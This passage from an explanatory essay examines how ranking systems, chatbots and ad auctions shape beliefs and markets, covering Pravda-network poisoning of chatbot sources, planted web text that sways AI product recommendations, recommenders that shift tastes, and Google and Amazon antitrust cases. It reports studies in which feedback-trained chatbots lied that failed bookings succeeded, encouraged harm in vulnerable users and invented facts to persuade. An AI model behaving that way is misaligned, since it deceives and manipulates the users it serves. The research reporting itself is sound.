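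Gehrke's company advises campaigns and has an interest in making the problem sound urgent. Neither audit measured whether the answers changed anybody's vote.

### The Pravda network

Propagandists can use the same methods with less regard for the truth. In February 2024 the French government agency VIGINUM exposed a network of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. The Pravda network, as it became known, published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). Researchers at NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, think its articles are meant mainly for AI systems. The articles could reach a chatbot through its training data or through the pages it retrieves to answer questions.

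Audits disagree about how well this works. In June 2024, NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated claims from a Russian network of fake local news sites in a third of their answers (Sadeghi, 2024). In March 2025, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a different Russian network, Pravda, 33% of the time.

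A peer-reviewed audit conducted the following month, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much less. On 22 April 2025, researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Britain and Switzerland and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim. Pravda sites appeared as sources in 34 answers (8%), and four of those used them to support a false claim.

The difference probably comes mostly from the questions. Almost all the citations of Pravda sites came from ten narrow questions, some taken from NewsGuard, that closely matched stories on those sites. Three broader questions, about false claims that reputable outlets had widely debunked, produced hardly any. The April researchers also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

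The researchers conclude that the cause is "data voids", topics on which little reliable information exists, and that there is little evidence of deliberate manipulation. But manipulation can work through data voids, because someone who wants a chatbot to repeat a false story has good reason to choose a topic that no reputable outlet covers. The researchers accept that people may create data voids on purpose. Their audit is reassuring about ordinary questions on the war in Ukraine, but less so about the first hours of a new rumour, before anyone has debunked it.

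Both audits used questions about known false claims, so neither shows how often ordinary users get such answers. They are also more than a year and a half old, and chatbots have changed a lot since then.

### Manipulators against platforms

AI companies can respond by filtering training text and search results. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes removing Pravda sites, along with other sites under EU sanctions, from a multilingual model's training text. This doesn't stop a chatbot from retrieving such pages later. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) proposes that the LLM judge each search result before writing. It would use reliable pages freely, use suspicious ones only if necessary, and ignore the rest.

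Martinez warns that a strict filter may penalise small businesses that honestly describe their products, while a loose one favours whoever can publish the most pages. Manipulators can also test their text against the filter until it passes, much as CORE tests text against a ranking.

Individual sellers have little reason to stop manipulating AI search systems. In an experiment described by Martinez, Nestaas and colleagues planted text on web pages to make these systems favour a fictitious camera, and its recommendation rate rose from 34% to 59%. When many sellers do this, however, the recommendation rates of all their products fall. Each seller still gains by manipulating, whatever the others do, but together they end up worse off than if nobody had.

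Sellers and propagandists gain more from manipulating an AI system when more people use it. If 10 million people a month ask one chatbot which headphones to buy, a seller who changes one answer in a hundred reaches 100,000 of them. Without the chatbot, the seller would have had to approach thousands of shops and magazines separately, and most would have refused.

Current AI systems still differ enough to limit how widely one manipulation works. In a test by Kong and colleagues, any two of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok agreed on the best product for only 49% to 66% of brands, and the text that won on all three came last with Claude. Updates can also suddenly undo a manipulator's work. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, Allouah and colleagues found that the model's preference switched from the bottom row of the page to the top.

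The owner of a popular system can also fix a weakness for every user at once. But the owner has to notice the weakness first, and shoppers who get slightly worse recommendations are unlikely to complain.

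## Can a system shape people's choices without anyone intending it?

An AI system might steer people without anyone intending it, because steering raises the number its designers built it to maximise. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made a well-known version of this argument in *Human Compatible* (2019). He thinks a feed that maximises clicks does better to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" than to show people what they already like to click on. He argues that people with extreme political views are more predictable, so a feed would gain clicks by making its users more extreme. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, calls the claim "pretty bold and surprising".

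### A feed that changes its own audience

A small invented model shows how this could work. A feed shows one person ten posts a day, either all about cooking or all about politics. The person always clicks on three of the ten cooking posts. At first they click on only two of ten political posts, but every day of politics makes them a little more interested, up to a limit of six clicks. If $p_t$ is the number of clicks on the $t$-th day of politics, then

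$$p_1 = 2, \qquad p_{t+1} = \min(p_t + 0.2,\; 6)$$

The system's reward is the total number of clicks over the whole period. One policy follows the person's current taste and so shows cooking every day. The other shows politics every day, which changes the person's taste. The last column of the table gives the number of clicks the same posts would have received if the person's tastes had never changed.

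| Policy | Clicks on day 1 | Clicks on day 30 | Total over 30 days | Total by starting tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve today's taste (cooking) | 3 | 3 | 90 | 90 |
| Shift the taste (politics) | 2 | 6 | 138 | 60 |

The politics policy is behind for ten days, draws level at 33 clicks on day 11, and then stays ahead. A system that counts only today's clicks will therefore choose cooking, while one that plans for a month will choose politics. Neither system has any rule about politics or changing minds. The politics policy earns 53% more clicks, but it is a third worse when judged by the tastes the person started with.

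If the drift were slower, with each day of politics adding 0.02 clicks instead of 0.2, the politics policy would need 101 days to catch up, and a system would have to plan more than three months ahead for that policy to be worthwhile.

A short-sighted system can also shift tastes by accident. Suppose a dramatic election week raises the person's interest in politics to just over three clicks. The policy that serves today's taste now switches to politics, and the person's interest climbs to six clicks without the system planning it. In *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue more generally that a system is often not neutral towards the preferences it learns.

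### Planning ahead and movable tastes

Russell later worked on a simulation of this argument with Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022). In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, they created artificial users whose tastes gradually moved towards whatever they expected the feed to offer. Some tastes made users choose less randomly, which let a recommender get more engagement from them. The researchers compared a recommender that maximised immediate engagement with one trained to maximise engagement over many steps.

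The long-term recommender scored 7.49 for engagement, compared with 5.71 for the short-term one, by pushing most users towards the same small range of tastes. When Carroll and colleagues scored the same recommendations by the tastes users had started with, the long-term recommender got −0.08 and the short-term one 1.99. A third recommender, which lost points for moving users away from their original or "natural" tastes, scored 6.21 on that measure. Its engagement score was 5.28, about 30% below that of the unrestricted long-term recommender, a drop the researchers call slight.

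The researchers designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and they acknowledge that this will not be true everywhere. The simulation shows that the argument is coherent, but it gives little evidence of how often real feeds behave this way.

The argument assumes that the system can connect today's recommendation with clicks much later, that people's tastes can change, and that some tastes bring in more clicks than others. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) examined the first condition in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They start from a recommender that is scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by making better predictions or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. They call this change auto-induced distributional shift, meaning that an algorithm's behaviour alters the data it later receives. Individual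 users may develop new interests, or the users who are hard to predict may leave.

An incentive to change users' interests can exist without affecting a system's behavior if the system learns only from immediate results, because the benefit comes later. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden, and showed that a change in training can reveal it. They simulated a simple news site where readers grow more interested in whatever topic appears at the top. They trained recommenders in groups of 20 and regularly replaced the worst fifth with slightly altered copies of the best. Each recommender still learned only from its immediate predictions, but the groups became accurate sooner than recommenders trained without this selection, and their readers' interests changed faster and further.

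The toy site's design guaranteed some drift, so the informative result is that selection increased it. This probably matters for real platforms, which test different rankings on different groups of users and keep the rankings that bring people back. Such tests can favour a ranking that shifts people's tastes, even if it predicts only the next click.

Deployed recommenders partly meet the planning condition. Systems like X's score each post by what the user is likely to do with it now, which resembles the short-sighted policy. But in 2022, Carroll and colleagues described training for long-term engagement as a growing trend, with notable work at YouTube and Meta and significant performance gains. The title of *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) suggests that researchers have continued in this direction.

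It is less clear whether tastes move enough. Some opinions moved within weeks in the X experiment, but the six-month experiment on three platforms showed little sign of such effects building up. If tastes shift slowly or only a little, steering them would be worthwhile only to a system that optimizes over a very long period. According to Carroll and colleagues, as of 2022 nobody had measured how much undesirable shifting happens in practice.

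A lasting change in a user's feed also doesn't prove that the user's interests have changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes how temporarily promoting one category of content changes people's feeds even after the campaign ends, because the recommender learns from their responses. The recommender may only have detected an interest they already had.

### Political posts that users did not want

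A ranking system can show people things they would rather not see even if nobody intends it to. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter (now X) for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). They recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

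The ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24). They also left readers feeling worse about those opponents (0.17).

Users also said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one they were shown. Overall, they slightly preferred the tweets from the ranked feed (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they preferred the political tweets from the chronological feed (by 0.18 standard deviations). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. A feed can therefore keep people on a site longer while showing them political posts they want less.

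The audit covered a single point in time, so it can't show whether anyone's tastes changed. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and judging tweets one by one in a survey differs from scrolling past them.

### Models trained to win an audience

LLMs can go further than a feed because they write the content as well as choose it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small, freely available models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning versions.

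The table covers the training method that also taught the models to predict what the audience thought of each version. The win rate is how often the trained model beat the same model before training, so 50% means no improvement. The last two columns give the share of texts that GPT-4o flagged for misrepresenting the product in the sales task and for disinformation in the other two tasks.

| Task and model | Win rate | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
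|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The false claims were often small. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone, and another raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80. The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout.

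The study's headline figures sound more dramatic than the results in its table. According to its summary, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The study measured "sales" as wins with simulated shoppers. The sales pair combines results from two training methods, and the election pair combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. Only the engagement pair describes one model trained in one way, and the 188.6% increase there is from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%.

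Still, El and Zou, who also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour, found that harmful content increased in nine of ten combinations of model and content type. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell. Real people also found the trained Llama more persuasive, preferring its sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), though they weren't buying anything.

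*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai et al., 2026) found a much larger effect when models were rewarded directly for changing a listener's mind. The models played prosecutors in 1,221 historical trials from London's Old Bailey, and another LLM played the juror. Each trial had a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could identify invented facts fairly reliably.

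The smaller model raised a juror's belief in conviction from 10% to about 59% before training and 96% after. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also invented more claims when they played a house seller or a nutritionist, roles they had not trained for.

Honest techniques such as logical argument also tended to change the juror's mind. The reward was the same for honest and dishonest methods, so training could reinforce whichever the model found first. Not all the fabrications were deliberate lies, since models became worse at recognising their own fabrications as training went on. In the British experiments, training by imitation did not make chatbots less accurate, so the training method probably matters.

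Developers also train chatbots on approval, such as a thumbs up from the user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this kind of training with a small Llama model and simulated users. In one task, the chatbot tried to book a trip but the booking tool failed. Users gave bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of travelling. On political questions, it learned to agree strongly with users, however extreme their views.

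In another task, the chatbot acted as a therapist for people tempted by harmful behaviour such as drug use. Only some users rewarded it for encouraging the behaviour. Even when they made up just 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice. The harm would hardly show in an average over all users. The manipulative models often scored no worse than before training on ordinary tests for flattery and toxic language. Extra safety training and filtering out bad conversations helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

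The researchers made the vulnerable users easy to spot by writing signs of gullibility into their backgrounds. Real people give subtler clues, but a chatbot that remembers months of conversation would have far more of them.

### Scam advertisements at Meta

A commercial system has shown a similar pattern. In November 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on internal Meta documents, in an article reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day and earned about $7 billion a year from them. According to the documents, people who clicked on scam advertisements were likely to see more of them, because Meta's system tries to match advertisements to each user's interests.

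An ad delivery system can steer scams toward gullible people without anyone intending it, and without any information about who is gullible. It treats a click on a fake investment offer as a sign of interest, like a click on a pair of shoes. If that click doubles the person's predicted chance of clicking on similar offers, from 1% to 2%, a scammer can win the next auction with half the bid. People who click on scams are presumably easier to defraud than people who don't, so those most at risk see more scams.

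It's possible that nobody at Meta intended that, but managers did choose how to respond. The documents show that Meta banned advertisers only when its software was at least 95% certain of fraud. It charged suspected advertisers below that threshold more to win an auction, to discourage them. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue.

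Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". He said the 0.15% was a projection, not a hard limit, and called an internal estimate that scams and banned goods would bring in 10% of 2024 revenue "rough and overly-inclusive". He also said user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and tests of the higher charges had shown fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue. Meta later told CBS News that it had removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in a year, 92% of them before anyone reported them (*Meta failed to protect social media users from scam ads, lawsuit alleges*).

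The replies to Reuters and CBS, as published, do not address the finding about people who click. Three alleged victims have since sued Meta, claiming that its algorithms actively distribute fraudulent advertisements to vulnerable consumers, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta sued over crypto fraud*. A judge dismissed an earlier, similar case, ruling that federal securities law overrode its claims.

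### Users' choices, surveys and retention

Much of what people see online reflects their own decisions. Milli and colleagues note that researchers once suspected that YouTube's recommendations led viewers to extremist channels, but later found that people often reached these channels through subscriptions and links from other sites.

Their own data also suggest that users want some of the hostility. When they re-ranked the tweets by what each person had asked to see, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. However, the researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and a platform with millions might find civil posts from the other side that people would welcome.

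Platforms also have reason not to maximise clicks alone, since users who regret the time they spend may leave. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that platforms survey users about individual posts and about their overall experience. Several companies told them that at least one model predicting survey answers about individual posts was associated with more users returning over the long term. Some of the companies' other surveys showed no such link, and Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence on the question.

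Surveys and retention targets would probably reduce content that people dislike when they see it, such as the political tweets in the Twitter audit, but they protect less against a gradual shift in taste. A retention target rewards a system for results weeks or months away, and Russell's argument depends on that long horizon. In the cooking and politics example, a person surveyed on day 30 would by then prefer politics and would probably say that the feed suited them.

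## How does control of ranking and advertising become economic power?

A company that ranks search results or products for millions of people can charge for the top positions. Search engines and online shops mostly do this through ad auctions, and the company running the auction sets its rules. Advertising brought in about 73% of the 2025 revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to The Indian Express' *Google should relax ad tech rules, appoint antitrust monitor, US judge finds*.

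### How an ad auction sets a price

Suppose three companies want to advertise to people who search for "standing desk", and the results page has two ad slots. The auction works like ChatGPT's, with relevance measured by the predicted chance of a click. Each company's quality-adjusted score is its bid multiplied by that chance, which is what the platform would expect to earn from showing the ad once if the company paid its full bid for a click.

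| Company | Bid per click | Predicted click rate | Score | Slot | Price per click |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | $4.00 | 5% | 0.20 | First | $3.60 |
| Birch | $3.00 | 6% | 0.18 | Second | $1.67 |
| Cole | $5.00 | 2% | 0.10 | None | – |

Each winner pays just enough to stay ahead of the next score. If $b_i$ is the bid and $q_i$ the predicted click rate of the company with the $i$-th highest score, its price per click is

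$$p_i = \frac{b_{i+1} \times q_{i+1}}{q_i}$$

Ashby pays 3 × 0.06 / 0.05 = $3.60, and Birch pays 5 × 0.02 / 0.06 = $1.67. Cole bid the most but gets nothing, because few people would click on its advertisement. The industry calls this a generalised second-price auction.

If an advertisement in the second slot gets half the clicks it would get in the first, 1,000 searches bring Ashby 50 clicks and Birch 30. The platform earns $180 from Ashby and $50 from Birch, or $230 in total.

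### Price rises that look like competition

The platform can earn more from the same three bids by changing the rules. It can set a reserve price, the lowest price at which it will sell a click, or change the predicted click rates. The table shows the effect of three such changes, none of which alters who gets which slot.

| Rule | Birch's price per click | Income per 1,000 searches |
|---|---|---|
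| Original auction | $1.67 | $230 |
| Reserve price of $2.50 | $2.50 | $255 |
| Cole's predicted click rate raised from 2% to 3% | $2.50 | $255 |
| "Soft" reserve price of $3.50 on the second slot | $3.00 | $270 |

If the highest bid is below a soft reserve, the bidder still wins the slot but pays its full bid, so Birch pays $3.00.

Birch would notice that its clicks cost more but couldn't tell why, because a reserve price of $2.50 has the same effect on its bill as an increase in Cole's bid from $5.00 to $7.50. Reserve prices have an ordinary use, since without one a lone bidder would get its clicks for almost nothing. They become a problem when advertisers think a rival set the price but the platform actually did.

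For years, Google adjusted its auctions to raise the price of text advertisements. It did so in small steps so that advertisers would mistake the increases for the auction's ordinary "noise", according to Judge Amit Mehta's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) for the US District Court for the District of Columbia. Trial slides from the Justice Department quote Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, agreeing that a monopolist could influence an auction's result by changing its algorithm.

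The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and 22 states sued Amazon on 31 August 2026. Amazon had told sellers that the winner of an auction pays one cent more than the next bidder, but the FTC alleges that it secretly added a soft reserve price from 2019. According to PPC Land, internal reports quoted in the complaint show that winners paid their full bid on 4% of clicks in autumn 2020 and on 79% by 2024.

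PPC Land also describes a February 2024 email exchange in which an advertiser's chief executive asked the head of Amazon's advertising business whether a $5 bid would cost $5 when competitors were bidding between $1.50 and $2.00. The reply explained the second-price rule, and the chief executive wrote back that he had set a $5 bid on every keyword as a result.

Amazon replies that no advertiser pays more than its bid, and that soft reserves reflect what a place is worth. It also says that the average cost of a click, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat from 2019 to 2024 while the average winning bid fell by half. But if bids halved and prices did not, winners must have paid about twice as large a share of their bids, which is roughly what the FTC alleges. Amazon says this happened because its software began to favour more relevant advertisements with lower bids, and prices would otherwise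 have fallen too far. On that account, advertisers missed a price cut.

The two sides' totals also use different baselines. Amazon estimates that advertisers saved more than $8 billion compared with an auction that ranked them by bid alone. According to The Next Web, regulators say advertisers have paid more than $20 billion extra since 2019, compared with the price the auction produced before Amazon applied the soft reserve. Both figures could be right, but only the regulators' baseline matches what Amazon had told its advertisers. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

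### Why advertisers stay

A company can't keep raising prices if its customers can easily leave. But advertisers go where the users are, and in 2020 Google handled about 90% of general searches in the United States. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements beside the results. A year later, he found that no rival had taken market share from it.

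*United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, a set of Justice Department trial slides, quotes the 2024 finding that Google had profitably raised prices "substantially above the competitive level". Google had also made its product worse for advertisers without losing them. Until 2014, a company selling desks could choose to show its ad only when someone typed its exact keyword or a close variant. Google removed that choice, which put more bidders into each auction and pushed up prices.

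However, Mehta did not find a monopoly in search advertising as a whole, which includes the advertisements Amazon sells in its own shop. Amazon's advertising revenue reached $19.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, 26% more than a year earlier and equivalent to about $80 billion a year, so Google has at least one large competitor for sellers' money. Worldwide spending on digital advertising was $424 billion in 2023 and could reach $605 billion in 2027, according to the other federal court that has ruled against Google.

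### Do shoppers pay for the advertisements?

If one click in 20 leads to a sale, Birch spends $33 on advertising for each desk it sells when a click costs $1.67 and $50 when a click costs $2.50. Birch could raise its price by $17, accept a smaller profit or advertise less.

Economic theory suggests that shoppers pay much of an advertising cost that all competing sellers bear, because no seller can undercut the others by avoiding it. But a seller that gets most of its customers through free links has less reason to raise its price. The FTC says the costs of Amazon's auctions "were largely passed on to American consumers". Amazon answers that the complaint cites no evidence of higher consumer prices and that the regulators' own model of the damage assumes prices were not higher.

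The weakest part of the argument that control of advertising harms the public is the step from advertising costs to consumer prices. Courts have found that Google overcharged advertisers, but much less is known about how much those overcharges raised prices in shops.

### Defaults, data and the next product

The evidence is much better on how Google kept its users. Judge Amit Mehta found that for over a decade Google paid phone makers, mobile networks and browser developers billions of dollars to make it the default search engine. Most people never change a default, and many don't know they have one. Rivals therefore received fewer searches, which left them with less of the data that search engines use to improve their results.

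Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025) tested the reasons for this loyalty in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, an experiment with 2,354 desktop users. Asking people to choose a search engine raised the share of Microsoft's Bing by only 1.1 percentage points. But when the researchers paid Google users to try Bing for two weeks, about a third chose to keep it. Many people who had avoided Bing had apparently underestimated it. The researchers' model also predicted that sharing Google's search and click data with Microsoft would change market shares only slightly.

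That prediction matters because sharing data is one of the main remedies in the search case. But the experiment covered only desktop computers and one rival, and data might help a new company more than it would help Microsoft, which already has many search users.

Finally, a company can use its power in one product to gain power in the next. Income from search can pay for the distribution of an AI assistant, and Google already has agreements with Samsung, Motorola and Lenovo to distribute or promote Gemini products. The states suing Google argue that it remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (quoted in Dreid, 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Nobody has yet shown that Google's money has shut out other chatbots, but Mehta took the risk seriously enough to include Gemini in the ban on exclusive contracts.

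### The search remedies

In September 2025, the US District Court for the District of Columbia refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but imposed these main rules for six years:

- Google may not sign exclusive contracts to distribute Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app.
- It may still pay to be the default, but may not make the payments depend on keeping its products in place for more than a year.
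- It must give qualified competitors some of its search index and data on how users behave, and sell them search results and text advertisements.
- It must publicly disclose material changes to its ad auctions.

The disclosure rule addresses the hidden price rises, but it may miss small increases. Mehta thought that reporting every change would be too burdensome, and asked for rules aimed at changes that Google expects to raise a typical advertiser's price by more than some threshold. Google's earlier increases were deliberately small. Five increases of 2% each would raise prices by 10.4%, but with a 3% threshold, Google would not have to disclose any of them unless the rules added them up.

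Google and the government have both appealed. Google says that it earned its dominance (Koenig, 2026, *Google Makes Last DC Circ. Push Against DOJ's Search Win*). The government wants the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, 2026, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*). The court will hear arguments in January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*).

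The remedies have barely started to work, so it is too early to judge whether they weaken Google's position. At a hearing on 30 October 2026, nearly a year after his final orders, Mehta expressed concern that preparations for sharing data and search results were still dragging on (Koenig, 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*).

### The advertising-technology case

Google also runs much of the software that sells advertisements on other companies' websites. A news site uses a program called an ad server to decide which advertisement fills each space. The ad server can offer the space on an exchange, where advertisers bid for it. Google owns a leading ad server, DFP, and a leading exchange, AdX, and takes 20% of the price of each ad sold on the exchange.

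In April 2025 Leonie Brinkema, a federal judge in Virginia, ruled that Google had illegally monopolised both markets and tied the two products together. Google's rules had also favoured AdX over competing exchanges. One rule stopped websites from setting a higher minimum price for AdX than for its rivals.

In September 2026, Brinkema declined to make Google sell AdX. Google must instead end the tie, drop those rules and let competing ad servers receive AdX's bids on equal terms. The National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case* reports an estimate by the government's expert that ending the pricing rule alone would cut Google's fee from 20% to about 16.6%. A website would then keep 83.4 cents of each advertising dollar instead of 80, about 4% more.

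Judge Brinkema reasoned that the government had not shown a close enough link between Google's illegal conduct and its monopolies to justify a break-up, because lawful advantages had also contributed to Google's success. Google plans to appeal against part of the ruling that it broke the law. The European Commission, which has pursued Google over the same conduct, says that only a sale of part of the business would fix the problem, according to Constantin (2026), in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, thinks that the two American rulings together change very little for Google's monopolies.

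### Ranking one's own products first

A platform can profit from ranking, even without charging for placement, by favoring its own products or services, a practice called self-preferencing. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for placing its own price-comparison service, Google Shopping, at the top of its search results while its algorithms demoted competing services. The Commission found that even the highest-ranked rival appeared, on average, on the fourth page.

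The Commission found that traffic to Google's service had risen 45-fold in Britain and 35-fold in Germany since the conduct began in each country. Some rivals had suddenly lost 85% of their visits from Google in Britain and up to 92% in Germany. These sudden drops are better evidence that the conduct mattered, because Google's service could have grown by improving.

Google argued that it had improved its results for shoppers, and that comparison sites compete with Amazon and eBay, which were thriving. The EU's highest court rejected its final appeal in September 2024. American regulators had investigated similar conduct but closed the case in 2013, accepting that Google could plausibly justify its changes as improvements. In 2025, Mehta also refused to ban self-preferencing, because he saw no legal or factual basis for a ban in a case about default contracts.

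Amazon sells its own brands alongside those of sellers who depend on it. *Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2023) used a browser extension to record what a panel of shoppers saw. Amazon's brands ranked higher than products with similar observable features. This advantage was 30% to 60% as large as the one sponsored products received.

Amazon denies favouring its own brands in search results, and they might rank above comparable products for reasons the researchers couldn't observe, such as fewer returns. Waldfogel's *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act* (2024) addresses this problem by comparing rankings before and after September 2023, when the EU named Amazon as one of the companies subject to a new law that restricts self-preferencing. Soon afterwards, the ranking advantage of Amazon's brands over comparable products fell from about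 30 places to about 20, while the rankings of other major brands barely changed. A sudden change in product quality is unlikely to explain this.

Neither study measured how much shoppers lost. If the favoured product is about as good as the one it displaces, most of the harm falls on the competing seller. Shoppers suffer later if sellers stop developing products they expect Amazon to rank below its own.

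### Chatbots as competitors

Chatbots give people an alternative to Google Search. In 2025, an Apple executive told the US District Court for the District of Columbia that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had recently fallen for the first time in 22 years, possibly because people were using chatbots instead. But AI Overviews had increased Google's total searches in the United States by 1.5% to 2%, and at the time people rarely asked chatbots shopping questions, which are the searches advertisers pay most to appear in.

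Chatbot use was also concentrated. Google estimated that in March 2025 ChatGPT received 1.2 billion queries a day, compared with more than 200 million for Meta AI, 140 million for the Gemini app, and 155 million for Grok, DeepSeek and Perplexity combined. By these figures, ChatGPT had about 70% of the total. The figures are more than a year and a half old, and Mehta heard evidence that the models were close in quality and kept overtaking one another.

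The chatbot companies also depend on older search engines for up-to-date information. Google supplies search results to Meta's models but turned down a similar request from OpenAI. Google also has power over website owners that a new chatbot company lacks. At the time of the ruling, a news site that wanted to stay out of AI Overviews had to leave Google's search results altogether.

More competition for users may not make advertising cheaper. If each person asks only one chatbot for advice, a company selling desks must pay that chatbot's owner to reach that person, however many rivals there are. Economists call this a competitive bottleneck. Chatbot owners then compete hard for users by offering free and generous services, and recover the cost from sellers. The bottleneck weakens when people compare answers from several systems.

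OpenAI already sells advertisements beside ChatGPT's answers. Google told the court in 2025 that it wanted the Gemini app to send shopping questions to Search, where it could show advertisements. Both companies are therefore using chatbots in ways that could increase their share of sellers' spending. So far, though, the most likely result seems to be a few strong companies instead of one, which would be better for sellers than today's search market but far from open competition.

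### Free services and small sellers

The main argument for these businesses is that advertising pays for free search, maps and video. Mehta accepted a version of this argument when he refused to ban Google's payments for default status. He expected a ban to cause substantial, and in some cases crippling, harm to the companies that receive the payments, including makers of phones and browsers.

Advertising can also help unknown sellers. Amazon says that its early search results favoured products that already had many sales and reviews. Shoppers looking for phone cables saw familiar cables, while advertisements introduced them to portable chargers that did not yet rank near the top. Google's Lee-Anne Mulholland likewise called the company's advertising products "tools that help small businesses reach new customers and grow", as quoted in Marketing Brew's *Google won’t have to sell off ad exchange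 in ad-tech monopoly case*.

The eBay experiment supports this up to a point, since eBay's advertisements brought in new customers but wasted money on existing ones. But the auction also favours familiar brands. If people rarely click on Cole's advertisement because they have never heard of Cole, it must bid more than $9.00 a click to take the slot that costs Birch $1.67 a click. Amazon's system, which weighs relevance heavily, could put a new brand at the same disadvantage until it has evidence that shoppers like the product.

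Paid placements can also crowd out better results. In an earlier antitrust suit, the FTC accused Amazon of replacing relevant results with paid advertisements and deliberately adding "junk ads" that made its search worse, Digiday reported. Amazon said the challenged practices had brought shoppers more choice, lower prices and faster delivery.

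## How could this influence become political power?

A company that ranks what people see can gain political power without telling anyone how to vote. It could shift votes in a close election, choose which issues people think about, or give some politicians and news outlets a larger audience and others a smaller one. It could also gain leverage over politicians who fear losing their audience, or spend its profits on lobbying and campaigns.

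### Five routes

A company can move votes without changing anyone's mind. In 2010, Facebook encouraged 61 million users to vote, in an experiment that *Social influence and political mobilization* summarises. The message led about 60,000 more people to vote directly and another 280,000 through their close friends, or about one extra vote for every 180 people who received it. Facebook could have shown the message only to one party's supporters. At the same rate, a million of them would produce about 5,600 votes, and George W. Bush won Florida in 2000 by 537. (Some of the friends would vote for the other side.)

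Ranking can also change which problems seem urgent. In the experiment on X's feed, users who switched the algorithm on moved towards Republican priorities such as immigration and crime. Politicians may adapt to what spreads. *Blameocracy* (Bilotta, Binetti and Manferdini, 2026) classified 4.2 million tweets by members of Congress from 2012 to 2023. Tweets that blamed a political actor for a bad outcome got nearly four times as many retweets as tweets in other styles. Over the period, the share of tweets that assigned blame or claimed credit rose from about a fifth to nearly half. The researchers did not test whether Twitter's ranking caused that rise.

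A platform can help or harm a news outlet by changing how many people see its posts. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), an audit of Twitter just before it became X, found that accounts that linked heavily to outside websites lost exposure. The algorithm may simply have been designed to keep people on the platform, but a newspaper that depends on links loses readers whatever the reason.

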